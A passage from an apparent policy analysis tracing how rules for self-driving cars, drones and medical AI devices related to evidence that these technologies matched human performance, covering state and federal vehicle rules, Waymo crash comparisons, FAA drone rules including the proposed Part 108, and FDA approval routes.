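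Of the three, accidents are the easiest to credit by mistake. Cars crash every day, so some crash will come shortly before any rule about cars, whether or not it influenced the rule. Better evidence of influence would be a rule that addresses the specific failure, or officials dropping an earlier plan because of the accident. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review by Birkland and a colleague, argues that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields, which makes an accident's influence even harder to judge.

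Supporters of the 1938 drug law had been trying to pass a bill for four years when the poisonings happened. The deaths explain why Congress finally voted, but the bill already existed because officials and reformers thought the old law was too weak.

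## Self-driving cars: rules before and after cars matched human drivers

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011. The first good evidence that any such car crashed less than the average human driver came out in late 2023. In the twelve years between, states wrote binding rules, the US government ordered companies to report crashes, and European authorities adopted standards for how well the cars must drive. The necessity claim is therefore false for cars if it means that binding rules never come before a technology matches human performance. It is harder to tell whether matching human drivers affected regulation, because the cars became safer and more numerous at the same time.

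### The first state laws

Google announced its self-driving project in October 2010, when its cars still carried a person ready to take over. The next year it lobbied Nevada for a law. Almost no state prohibited self-driving cars, since legislators had never had a reason to, but investors prefer explicit permission. Nevada's law told its Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules on licensing, insurance and testing. The department finished them in February 2012 and licensed Google's first car that May, after officials rode in it. Google's request and Nevada's wish to attract the industry probably explain the law, since no accident prompted it.

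California's law followed in September 2012, and the governor signed it at Google's headquarters. It gave the state's DMV until the start of 2015 to write rules, and the rules for testing took effect in September 2014. A company needed a permit, a trained driver in the car and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent. It also had to report crashes and file a yearly count of "disengagements", times when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit. The DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the company moved them to Arizona, which required no permit.

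Rules for cars with nobody inside took longer. The DMV's draft of December 2015 would have required a licensed driver in every car, and Google objected. The DMV dropped that requirement in 2017, and the final rules took effect in April 2018. To carry the public, a company must describe the conditions in which its cars can drive and certify that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. The rules set no crash rate and no pass mark, so they belong at step four.

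### Federal guidance, a failed bill and a reporting order

During these years the federal government mostly gave advice. In May 2013 NHTSA recommended that states allow self-driving cars only for testing and not set safety standards while the technology was young. Its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 asked companies to voluntarily submit a safety assessment covering 15 topics. The policy also raised the possibility of requiring federal approval before sale, but this was never adopted. It would have reversed the American legal default, which allows sale without prior approval.

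In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how self-driving cars are designed or perform. It would also have let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 cars a year on the road without meeting existing vehicle standards, up from 2,500. A similar Senate bill cleared its committee that October, but several Democratic senators thought its safety provisions too weak, and it expired at the end of 2018. Companies had together asked for both bills, but neither became law. A new bill with the same name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), dates from January 2026.

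NHTSA took its first enforceable step aimed at automated driving in general in June 2021, when it ordered about a hundred companies to report crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems. It used its existing power to investigate defects, so it did not need a rulemaking. The agency has since eased the reporting duty, and in 2026 it asked the White House to renew it for three years with streamlined requirements.

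In March 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finished a rule it had proposed two years earlier. The rule adapted crash-protection standards that referred to steering wheels and driver's seats so that they also cover vehicles with neither. These vehicles must protect passengers as well as conventional cars do. The rule sets a performance standard for the body of the car, but not for how well the software drives.

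| Date | Action | Step | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Nevada law | 4 | Google's lobbying |
| September 2012 | California law | 4 | Google's support, Nevada's example |
| May 2013 | NHTSA policy statement | 2 | State laws |
| September 2014 | California testing permits | 4 | Deadline in the 2012 law |
| September 2016 | Federal policy | 2 | A promise in January, a Tesla death in May |
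| April 2018 | California driverless permits | 4 | Drafts since 2015, an Uber death in March |
| June 2021 | Federal crash-reporting order | 3 | Crashes involving driver assistance, a new administration |
| March 2022 | Federal rule on vehicles without manual controls | 5, for crash protection only | Makers' plans for such vehicles |
| November 2026 | California freeway restriction | 4, for one company | Cars entering construction zones |

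Only the last of these steps came after anyone had shown that a self-driving car matched human drivers.

### From disengagements to crash rates

The disengagement reports were the first public numbers on performance. Google's first report counted 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. In 2020 Waymo, as the project is now called, reported 21 in about 629,000 miles, or one every 30,000. That is a large improvement, but it can't show parity with human drivers, who have no disengagements. The counts are also easy to distort, because they rise with a nervous test driver, fall on quiet streets, and depend on each company's own judgment of which takeovers to report.

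Crash rates can be fairly compared with those of human drivers only once cars drive without a person ready to take over. Waymo opened such rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In September 2023 the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. It found no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims. That December, Waymo compared 7.13 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with human crash rates. It found 85% fewer crashes with injuries and 57% fewer crashes reported to the police. Both studies later passed peer review, but they rested on few events. Waymo estimated that its cars had avoided 17 injuries, which implies that human drivers would have had about 20 and its cars had about three.

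Waymo now lists a much longer record of about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix and 3% in Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers would have had, or 55 fewer, which implies that about three still happened. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), it also claimed 82% fewer crashes with injuries of any severity, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

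Most of these comparisons come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The main outside check is the insurance institute's study, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact size of the gap, but the error would have to be very large for Waymo's true crash rate to match or exceed that of human drivers.

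### How the human benchmark is built

Analysts start with police records of human crashes in the places where the robotaxis operate, and divide them by the miles people drive there. This gives a human crash rate. They multiply it by the robotaxis' own mileage to get the number of crashes people would have had, and compare that with the number the robotaxis did have:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes ÷ expected human crashes)

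Comparing robotaxi and human crash rates involves a choice about each input that can change the result considerably. Police never hear of many minor crashes, and NHTSA has estimated that they miss about a third of those with injuries. Robotaxi companies must report theirs under the federal order. Suppose police record 3 injury crashes per million human miles and a robotaxi fleet reports 4. The fleet's rate appears to be a third higher. But if police missed a third of the human crashes, the true human rate is 4.5 and the fleet's rate is 11% lower.

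Location matters as much. If people in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, they average 2.8. Robotaxis that do three-fifths of their driving downtown would average 4.4 at human skill. A fleet with a rate of 3.5 would therefore be worse than the city's average but better than human drivers on the same mix of streets. Waymo publishes what it calls a dynamic benchmark to adjust for this. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) also notes that NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025, which can affect comparisons over time.

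The benchmark also leaves things out. An earlier edition of Waymo's data hub used human crash rates for surface streets only, so it could not show how the cars compared on freeways. Many of the human drivers in the benchmark have older cars than Waymo's. A crash rate also misses bad driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus.

Deaths are still too rare to settle anything. Even 271 million miles of human driving would produce only about three. The date of parity therefore depends on what one counts:

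| Measure | Human group | When evidence of parity appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Insured drivers in the same areas | September 2023 |
| Crashes with any injury | Average drivers in three cities | December 2023 |
| Crashes with serious injury | Average drivers in Waymo's cities | 2025 |
| Crash rate, by outside researchers | Drivers in the same places | July 2026 |
| Deaths | Average drivers | Not yet |
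| Safe driving in general | Careful and competent drivers | No agreed measure |

All of these dates apply to one company operating in a few mostly warm cities. No rival had published a comparable record by 2023, so a regulator looking at the whole industry could reasonably say that self-driving cars did not yet match human drivers.

### Four accidents and what followed

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The Transportation Department had already promised guidance on self-driving cars that January, before the crash. It released the policy in September, less than three months after the death became public. The long series of Autopilot crashes probably influenced regulators more than this one did. By mid-2021 NHTSA had opened about 30 investigations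 of Tesla crashes, and that June it ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance as well as self-driving cars.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later but left in place an order, then less than a month old, that allowed cars with nobody inside. California's driverless rules took effect on schedule two weeks after the death. In Washington the death probably helped stop the Senate bill, which the industry wanted, by strengthening senators who thought its safety provisions were weak.

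On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The DMV acted under its 2018 permit rules and NHTSA under its 2021 order. Because these rules already existed, the DMV could respond within weeks, while a new rule would have taken years. Waymo kept its permits throughout.

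California's freeway restriction of 11 November 2026 is the hardest case to reconcile with the parity claim. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were setting up a blockade (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety", because similar incidents had happened before and earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped them. It restricted Waymo's existing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Days later, Waymo issued two federal recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control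 (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

The DMV thus restricted the company with the best safety record in the industry because of incidents that injured nobody. The remedy closely fits the specific failure that prompted it. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is a kind of performance requirement, but it applies to only one company, has no published pass mark, and does not refer to how well people drive.

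### The planned federal driving standard

In 2026 NHTSA scheduled a rulemaking called "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment", with an advance notice due that October. The notice would ask the public for objective, practicable and repeatable ways to test the abilities a self-driving system needs. NHTSA's first attempt, a notice published in December 2020, led to no standard. The new notice appears not to have come out by early December 2026. In early September, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer 2026) described it as still in development. Even once it is published, it will count only as study on the scale of engagement.

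Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is paying $5 million for a three-year consortium to gather data for the standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Morrison's deadline looks optimistic, since that work could last until 2029. The electric-car standard took almost nine years from its opening notice, even though its hazards were much easier to measure.

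The officials in charge of the plan have cited safety problems and differing state laws, but none has said that the time has come because the cars now drive as well as people. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported the plan alongside a run of mishaps in which Waymo cars had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison also told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Transportation Department as calling a car that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". Officials also say that companies face a patchwork of state laws, which a national standard would replace, and the government classes the project as deregulatory for that reason.

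The national strategy of September 2026 has the same mixture. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" alongside less red tape. The strategy is not binding, as Fischer notes, though it replaces the department's earlier policy statements. Most of the federal rules already in progress remove obstacles. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has also granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

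The timing fits the sufficiency claim reasonably well, since NHTSA took up the standard again within three years of the December 2023 study. But good performance may have mattered mainly because it put more cars on the road. Waymo's driverless mileage grew about 38-fold between that study and June 2026, so its cars met far more construction crews and school buses. A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still fail at things that almost every driver manages, and officials saw those failures.

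### Parity as a legal test

Britain wrote the human comparison into its Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024. Vehicles authorized under the Act should match a careful and competent driver and make the roads safer than they would be without them. The wording is close to that of the existing offense of careless driving, which a driver commits by falling below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that standard to particular acts and not to crash statistics, which helps explain why nobody can say when a fleet has met it. A judge can decide whether one lane change was careless without knowing how often careful people crash, but a minister deciding whether to authorize a car needs some way to judge a whole system from single maneuvers.

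In 2018 Parliament made insurers liable for accidents that an insured car causes while driving itself, before any car on British roads qualified as self-driving. In 2025 the government planned to have the full authorization scheme running in the second half of 2027. Under this system, cars must match human drivers before they can enter the market, so the law had to be in place first.

Germany regulated just as early, but did not require cars to match human drivers. A law of June 2017 allowed cars to drive themselves as long as a driver stayed ready to take over, and another in July 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under remote human supervision. The 2021 law requires a vehicle to obey traffic rules, avoid accidents and stop safely if it cannot continue. A government ethics commission had said in 2017 that licensing automated driving systems was justified only if they were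 expected to cause less harm than human drivers, but the 2021 law contains no such comparison.

UN Regulation 157 is the most direct evidence against the claim that regulators wait for a technology to match human performance. It was adopted in June 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. No carmaker was selling such a system at the time. The regulation includes a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. The system must prevent any collision that this modelled driver could have prevented.

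If an automated car is traveling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in front at a steady 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.4 meters before the model driver starts to brake, and by about 3.6 more before the speeds match. If the gap was longer than 10 meters at the start, a careful human would have avoided the crash, so the automated car must too. If it was shorter, the regulation treats the crash as one a person could not have prevented. Authorities combine tests like this with drives on real roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work.

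This performance standard set a human benchmark three years before the first evidence that driverless cars matched people on ordinary streets. Regulators could do this because the task was so narrow. Keeping a lane in slow motorway traffic involves few kinds of danger, and engineers can simulate them. The EU's 2022 rules for fully driverless vehicles had to cover far more, and for overall safety they give only an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo had driven without a human by June 2026.

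A UN working party has since drafted a global regulation for automated driving in general, and in early 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on it to help decide the American position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants changes to the draft. Audits, in which an inspector judges a company's safety case, suit European prior approval much better than American self-certification. Europe could therefore adopt the draft fairly easily, but it would need rewriting as tests before NHTSA could enforce it.

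## Drones: from a ban by default to rules for flight beyond sight

Almost no state prohibited self-driving cars, but when drones arrived, the law already forbade most of what they could do. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over a member country without that country's special authorization. American law counts any device meant for flight as an aircraft, and a civil aircraft generally needs a certificate that it is fit to fly. Both provisions are decades older than the four-rotor camera drone, so drones needed prior approval by default before they had much civilian use.

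The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its drone policy in a 2007 notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Nobody could fly a drone in the national airspace without specific authority. Government bodies could apply for a certificate if they showed that a collision with another aircraft was "extremely improbable", and the pilot or an observer usually had to stay within a mile of the drone. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, which ruled out flying for pay, and had granted five. Hobbyists could follow voluntary guidance from 1981. Some businesses had also been relying on that guidance, but the FAA told them it did not apply to them.

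### The Pirker case and the first exemptions

In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to integrate civil drones safely into the airspace by September 2015, write a rule for small drones, and set up six test ranges. The industry's trade association had lobbied for the law. Privacy had also become a significant issue in Congress, according to *Pilotless Drones* (Elias, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report. The law let the FAA exempt some drones from the airworthiness certificate while it wrote the general rule, and barred it from making new rules for hobbyists' model aircraft.

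Meanwhile, the FAA had trouble punishing people who ignored its ban. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, was paid to film the University of Virginia's campus with a foam plane weighing about five pounds. The FAA sought a $10,000 fine for careless or reckless flying, alleging that he had flown through a tunnel with cars in it, near a heliport and straight at a person who had to get out of the way. In March 2014 an administrative judge dismissed the case. He reasoned that the FAA had historically treated model planes differently from aircraft, that its 2007 notice was only a statement of policy, and that its definition of an aircraft would also cover a paper plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the decision that November and held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, manned or unmanned, large or small.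 Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

For eight months, it was doubtful whether the FAA could enforce its ban on small commercial drones. The 2007 notice was guidance, which is step two on the scale of engagement, and its legal force came entirely from older law.

The FAA granted the first exemptions for commercial drone flights in September 2014 to six film and television companies, with the support of Hollywood's trade association. It required licensed pilots, closed sets and flights within the operator's sight. These conditions were binding rules at step four, written for one company at a time. By the time a general rule took effect in August 2016, the FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions.

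Approving each aircraft separately worked badly for a technology that changed every few months. In March 2015 an Amazon executive told a Senate committee that the company had already stopped flying the drone model the FAA had just approved. Amazon was testing newer ones abroad.

### Part 107 and the identification rules

The Federal Register (2016) published the general rule, known as Part 107, on 28 June 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds. Operators must pass a written test, keep the drone in sight, fly no higher than 400 feet in most places and give way to every other aircraft. The FAA required no test of how well the drone flies, and it left the hardest technical task, spotting other aircraft, to a person on the ground. Nearly half a million people have since qualified as remote pilots, according to *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026).

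Worries about security and collisions produced a much faster rule. In January 2015 a small drone crashed on the White House grounds. By 9 August pilots had reported more than 650 drone sightings that year, compared with 238 in all of 2014. In October the government announced that owners would have to register their drones, and the requirement took effect on 21 December. The FAA skipped the usual comment period by issuing an interim final rule. The sightings were weak evidence, since pilots often could not be sure that the object was a drone. The haste also led to a legal setback in 2017, when a court struck down the rule for hobbyists under the 2012 Act. Congress restored it later that year.

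Security concerns also delayed rules that the industry wanted. Police and security agencies objected to routine flights over people while they could not tell whose drone was overhead. The FAA's *Safe and Secure Operations of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an advance notice, cites public safety and national security concerns as the reason for considering further rules. In January 2021 the agency published the Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location, together with a rule that allows flights over people and at night.

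The rule on flights over people contains the first American performance standard for small drones. In one category, a falling drone may not injure a person more severely than a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about the energy of a one-pound object after an 11-foot fall. In a more restricted category, the limit is 25 foot-pounds. Neither limit is based on how well people fly, just as crash standards for driverless cars don't measure how well the cars drive.

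### What it would mean to match a pilot

For drones that share the sky with planes, the task that matters legally is avoiding collisions, so speed and accuracy are poor measures of parity. *Right-of-way rules*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires everyone operating an aircraft to stay alert "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" when the weather permits. A pilot who must give way has to stay "well clear" when passing the other aircraft, but the regulation doesn't specify a distance.

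A drone flying out of its operator's sight needs detect-and-avoid equipment to avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the options. The most common is a receiver for ADS-B, a signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position. It works well at a range of miles but cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast, such as many gliders and crop dusters. Cameras can detect those aircraft but may confuse them with birds. Microphones pick up wind and traffic noise, and ground radar covers only one area.

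Engineers usually test such equipment by simulating many encounters between a drone and a manned aircraft, with and without the equipment, and supplementing the simulations with test flights. The main result is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the equipment ÷ near-collisions without it

ASTM, a private standards body, judges a small drone's collision-avoidance equipment by comparing the number of near-collisions in simulated encounters when the equipment is working with the number when nobody reacts. A near-collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. The highest ratio ASTM allows is 0.30 for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and 0.18 for those that do. At a ratio of 0.30, 300 near-collisions still happen for every 1,000 that would happen if nobody reacted.

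These limits compare the equipment with doing nothing, so they do not show whether it matches a pilot. In flight tests by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, private pilots who had no warning that another plane was approaching spotted it in 36 of 64 encounters. They missed the other 44%, so their risk ratio would have been about 0.44 even if every sighting had come early enough to avoid a collision. By that rough comparison, equipment that just meets the 0.30 limit is better than a pilot.

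But when two manned aircraft meet, both pilots are looking. If each misses the other 44% of the time, and independently, both miss in about 19% of encounters. A small drone is hard for the other pilot to see, so its equipment would need a ratio of about 0.19 to keep the danger the same. Equipment with a ratio of 0.30 is better than one pilot but worse than two. The test was small, and real pilots sometimes get warnings from air traffic control, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the problem than for dating when equipment matched human pilots. The closest thing to a claim of parity in GAO's report is a manufacturer's statement that cameras can spot hard-to-see aircraft better than a human observer.

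### Waivers and trials as sources of evidence

Part 107 allows the FAA to waive many of its limits for an operator who shows that a flight will be safe. The agency learned mainly from these waivers. In 2019, after granting more than a thousand waivers for night flights, it proposed allowing such flights for everyone and cited the safety record of those made under waivers. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls this a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations provided data for later safety protocols.

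Organized trials did the same for harder tasks. A pilot program with state, local and tribal governments ran from 2017 to 2020, and its successor, BEYOND, ran from 2020 to 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA announced a second phase of BEYOND in August 2026, with eight new participants and changed performance measures. In a trial around Dallas, competing delivery companies share flight plans so that their drones stay apart. The FAA concluded from this trial that companies can run much of such a traffic system themselves, and GAO reports that the agency used this finding in its proposal for flight beyond sight.

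The Dallas companies had agreed to a common standard and knew that the FAA was watching, so the trial shows less about how careless operators would behave. By December 2025 the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flight beyond sight, but most relied on ADS-B, so they provide little evidence about aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Collisions are also too rare for a record without one to prove much. NTSB officials told GAO that only five of their 37 domestic drone investigations since 2006 involved a midair collision with a manned aircraft.

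Much of the experience also came from other countries. Zipline, an American company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, passed one million commercial deliveries on four continents by April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It made some of those deliveries under FAA waivers and test programs.

Waivers also took staff away from writing standards. FAA officials told GAO that they have to assess each application individually because no common standards exist for the detect-and-avoid equipment operators propose. They also said that waivers and the current rulemaking had used up limited resources they might have spent planning how drones and other aircraft will communicate.

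### The proposal for flight beyond sight

The FAA opened the rulemaking in 2021 and appointed an advisory committee, whose *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022) came out the following March. A draft rule reached the White House but was returned to the agency when the Biden administration ended, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Congress had set a deadline of September 2024, which the FAA missed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered a proposal within 30 days, and the FAA published *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) on 7 August.

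The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace most individual waivers with two kinds of authorization. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes permits for lower-risk operations and certificates, which involve closer review, for larger fleets and heavier or faster drones. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Manufacturers would test their drones against FAA-accepted industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. Operators would have to report flight hours, loss of control and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage.

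The most disputed part is who gives way. Part 107 requires a drone to yield to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would give it priority over a manned aircraft unless that aircraft is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. The drone would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that controlled airspace and over those areas. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed the change, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the comment period for two weeks.

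Under the proposal, the FAA would expect pilots to make their own aircraft visible electronically, and would not require drones in most places to see as well as a pilot. The agency's strategy report says it is time to move on from "looking out of plexiglass windows" to avoid collisions. Yet officials at its parent department told GAO in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid aircraft, because it misses those that do not broadcast and depends on GPS signals that can fail or be faked.

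Private pilots have the most to lose. Their association, AOPA (2025), wants right of way to keep depending on how easily an aircraft can maneuver. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter, and hang-glider pilots have told the FAA that they cannot yield to drones they can hardly see. The FAA plans requirements for a cheap portable device that would partly solve this problem. AOPA also complains that only drone interests led the advisory committee and that recommendations from manned aviation "were routinely minimized or dismissed entirely". Drone companies answer demands for more sensors by arguing that the extra weight would make collisions more damaging.

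As of 3 December 2026, the White House was still reviewing the final rule, which it had received on 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The review had exceeded the usual maximum of 120 days. Congress's deadline for the rule was 7 December.

### Europe's rules by risk

The EU adopted a single framework in 2019 and began applying it at the end of 2020, replacing national rules for drones under 150 kilograms that differed from country to country. The framework sorts flights by risk. In the "open" category, a drone under 25 kilograms that stays in sight and below 120 meters needs no prior approval. Flights beyond sight usually fall into the "specific" category, which requires the operator to get an authorization or, for some standard operations, file a declaration. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers, under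 rules similar to those for manned aircraft.

To get an authorization, an operator typically follows a method that national aviation authorities developed together. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and the population under its path, and the danger to other aircraft based on the airspace. The detect-and-avoid system must perform better in busier airspace. The maximum risk ratio is 0.66 in the quietest airspace where the method requires such a system, 0.33 in busier airspace and 0.1 in the busiest.

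Europe thus had published targets for detect-and-avoid performance in 2019. They are not a performance standard in the strict sense, because the method is an accepted way to comply with the law and authorities judge each application. For the quietest of those airspaces, the method's target is for operators to detect about half of nearby aircraft, close to the share that pilots detected in the Lincoln Laboratory tests. But the targets are based on traffic rather than human skill, so Europe did not need to wait for evidence that the technology matched pilots.

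### A drone that beat champion racers

The clearest case of a drone matching people came in drone racing. In August 2023, *Nature* published a study by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel on Swift, an autonomous racing drone. Swift raced three human champions, including a former Drone Racing League world champion, through seven gates on an indoor track. The pilots steered by live video from their drones and had a week to practice. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensor and computer, and had learned the course by trial and error in simulation. It won 15 of 25 races and had the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

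This meets the definition of parity. But Swift had learned only one track, and the researchers noted that people coped better with changes such as different lighting. Human pilots could also keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. In April 2025, a drone from the Delft University of Technology beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi, again on a prepared course.

No aviation regulator appears to have changed a rule in response to either result. The FAA's timeline of milestones lists exemptions for flight beyond sight in 2023 and does not mention racing. The lack of rule changes is only weak evidence against the sufficiency claim. Swift flew indoors, where the FAA has no airspace to protect, and Part 107 already covers autonomous drones flown outdoors for business. Winning a race also does not show whether a drone would detect a helicopter.

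### What prompted each step

| Date | Action | Step | What came just before | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | FAA policy notice | 2 | Businesses flying under hobby guidance | Existing law, more drones |
| February 2012 | US integration Act | 1, with an order to write rules | Lobbying by drone makers | Industry pressure |
| September 2014 | First commercial exemptions | 4, per company | Requests from film companies | Industry pressure |
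| December 2015 | US registration | 3 | Rising sightings, White House crash | Near misses and security |
| June 2016 | Part 107 | 4 | Thousands of exemptions, overdue order from Congress | Industry pressure |
| 2019 | EU framework | 4 | Differing national rules | A single market |
| January 2021 | Remote ID | 4 | Objections from security agencies | Security |
| January 2021 | Flights over people and at night | 5, for injury on impact | Waivers, Remote ID | Industry pressure |
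| August 2025 | Part 108 proposal | 4, once final | Executive order in June | Industry and White House pressure |

The industry asked for most of the rules that loosened the ban, while security and near misses explain most of the new restrictions, as one would expect where prior approval is the default. Accidents influenced the rules less than their publicity suggests. In 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Both operators had flown their drones out of their sight, which was already illegal, so the collisions showed an enforcement problem more than a missing rule.

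In Britain, reports of drones closed Gatwick Airport for parts of three days in December 2018 and disrupted about 1,000 flights. The police never found an operator. The disruption led the government to widen the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometer to about five within three months, even though no one had been injured and no drone had been recovered.

Performance mattered mostly in individual decisions about who could fly and where. The best evidence that regulators wait for a technology to match human performance is the long delay before a general rule on flight beyond sight, since replacing the operator's eyes is the hardest technical problem in the field. The FAA did want workable equipment before it made such flights routine, but it began the rulemaking without an agreed test of whether that equipment matched a pilot. Part of the delay also came from the change of administration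 and a long White House review.

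## Medical AI: approval that requires proof of performance

Medical software, like drones, arrived in a field where the law already required permission. A drone operator who wants a waiver only has to show that the flight will be safe, but a company with a new kind of diagnostic device also has to show the FDA that the device works. Companies therefore often produce evidence of performance because the FDA requires it, whereas the parity claim assumes that performance comes first and regulation follows.

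### Three routes to market

Congress gave the FDA its main powers over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women. The law covers software if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. It also puts any device unlike those already on sale into the highest risk class unless the FDA decides otherwise, so a company with a new kind of product has to go to the agency before selling it, however well it performs. The FDA's list of AI devices begins in 1995 with PAPNET, a neural network that helped laboratories recheck Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer.

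Premarket approval, the strictest route, normally requires clinical evidence. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the De Novo route is for new devices of low to moderate risk with no similar predecessor. A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, with requirements that later products in the category must meet. Their makers can then use the 510(k) route by showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

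A 510(k) application often needs no new trial. In 2021 the FDA cleared an updated eye-screening system based only on software and usability tests, according to *K203629*, a summary of the decision by the consultancy Innolitics. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the FDA's list by 2025 were cleared through 510(k).

None of these routes requires a device to match a doctor. For premarket approval, the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and for 510(k) clearance, it compares the device with an older one. Software that performs worse than a specialist can still be worth approving if most patients never see a specialist.

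### The mammography software of 1998

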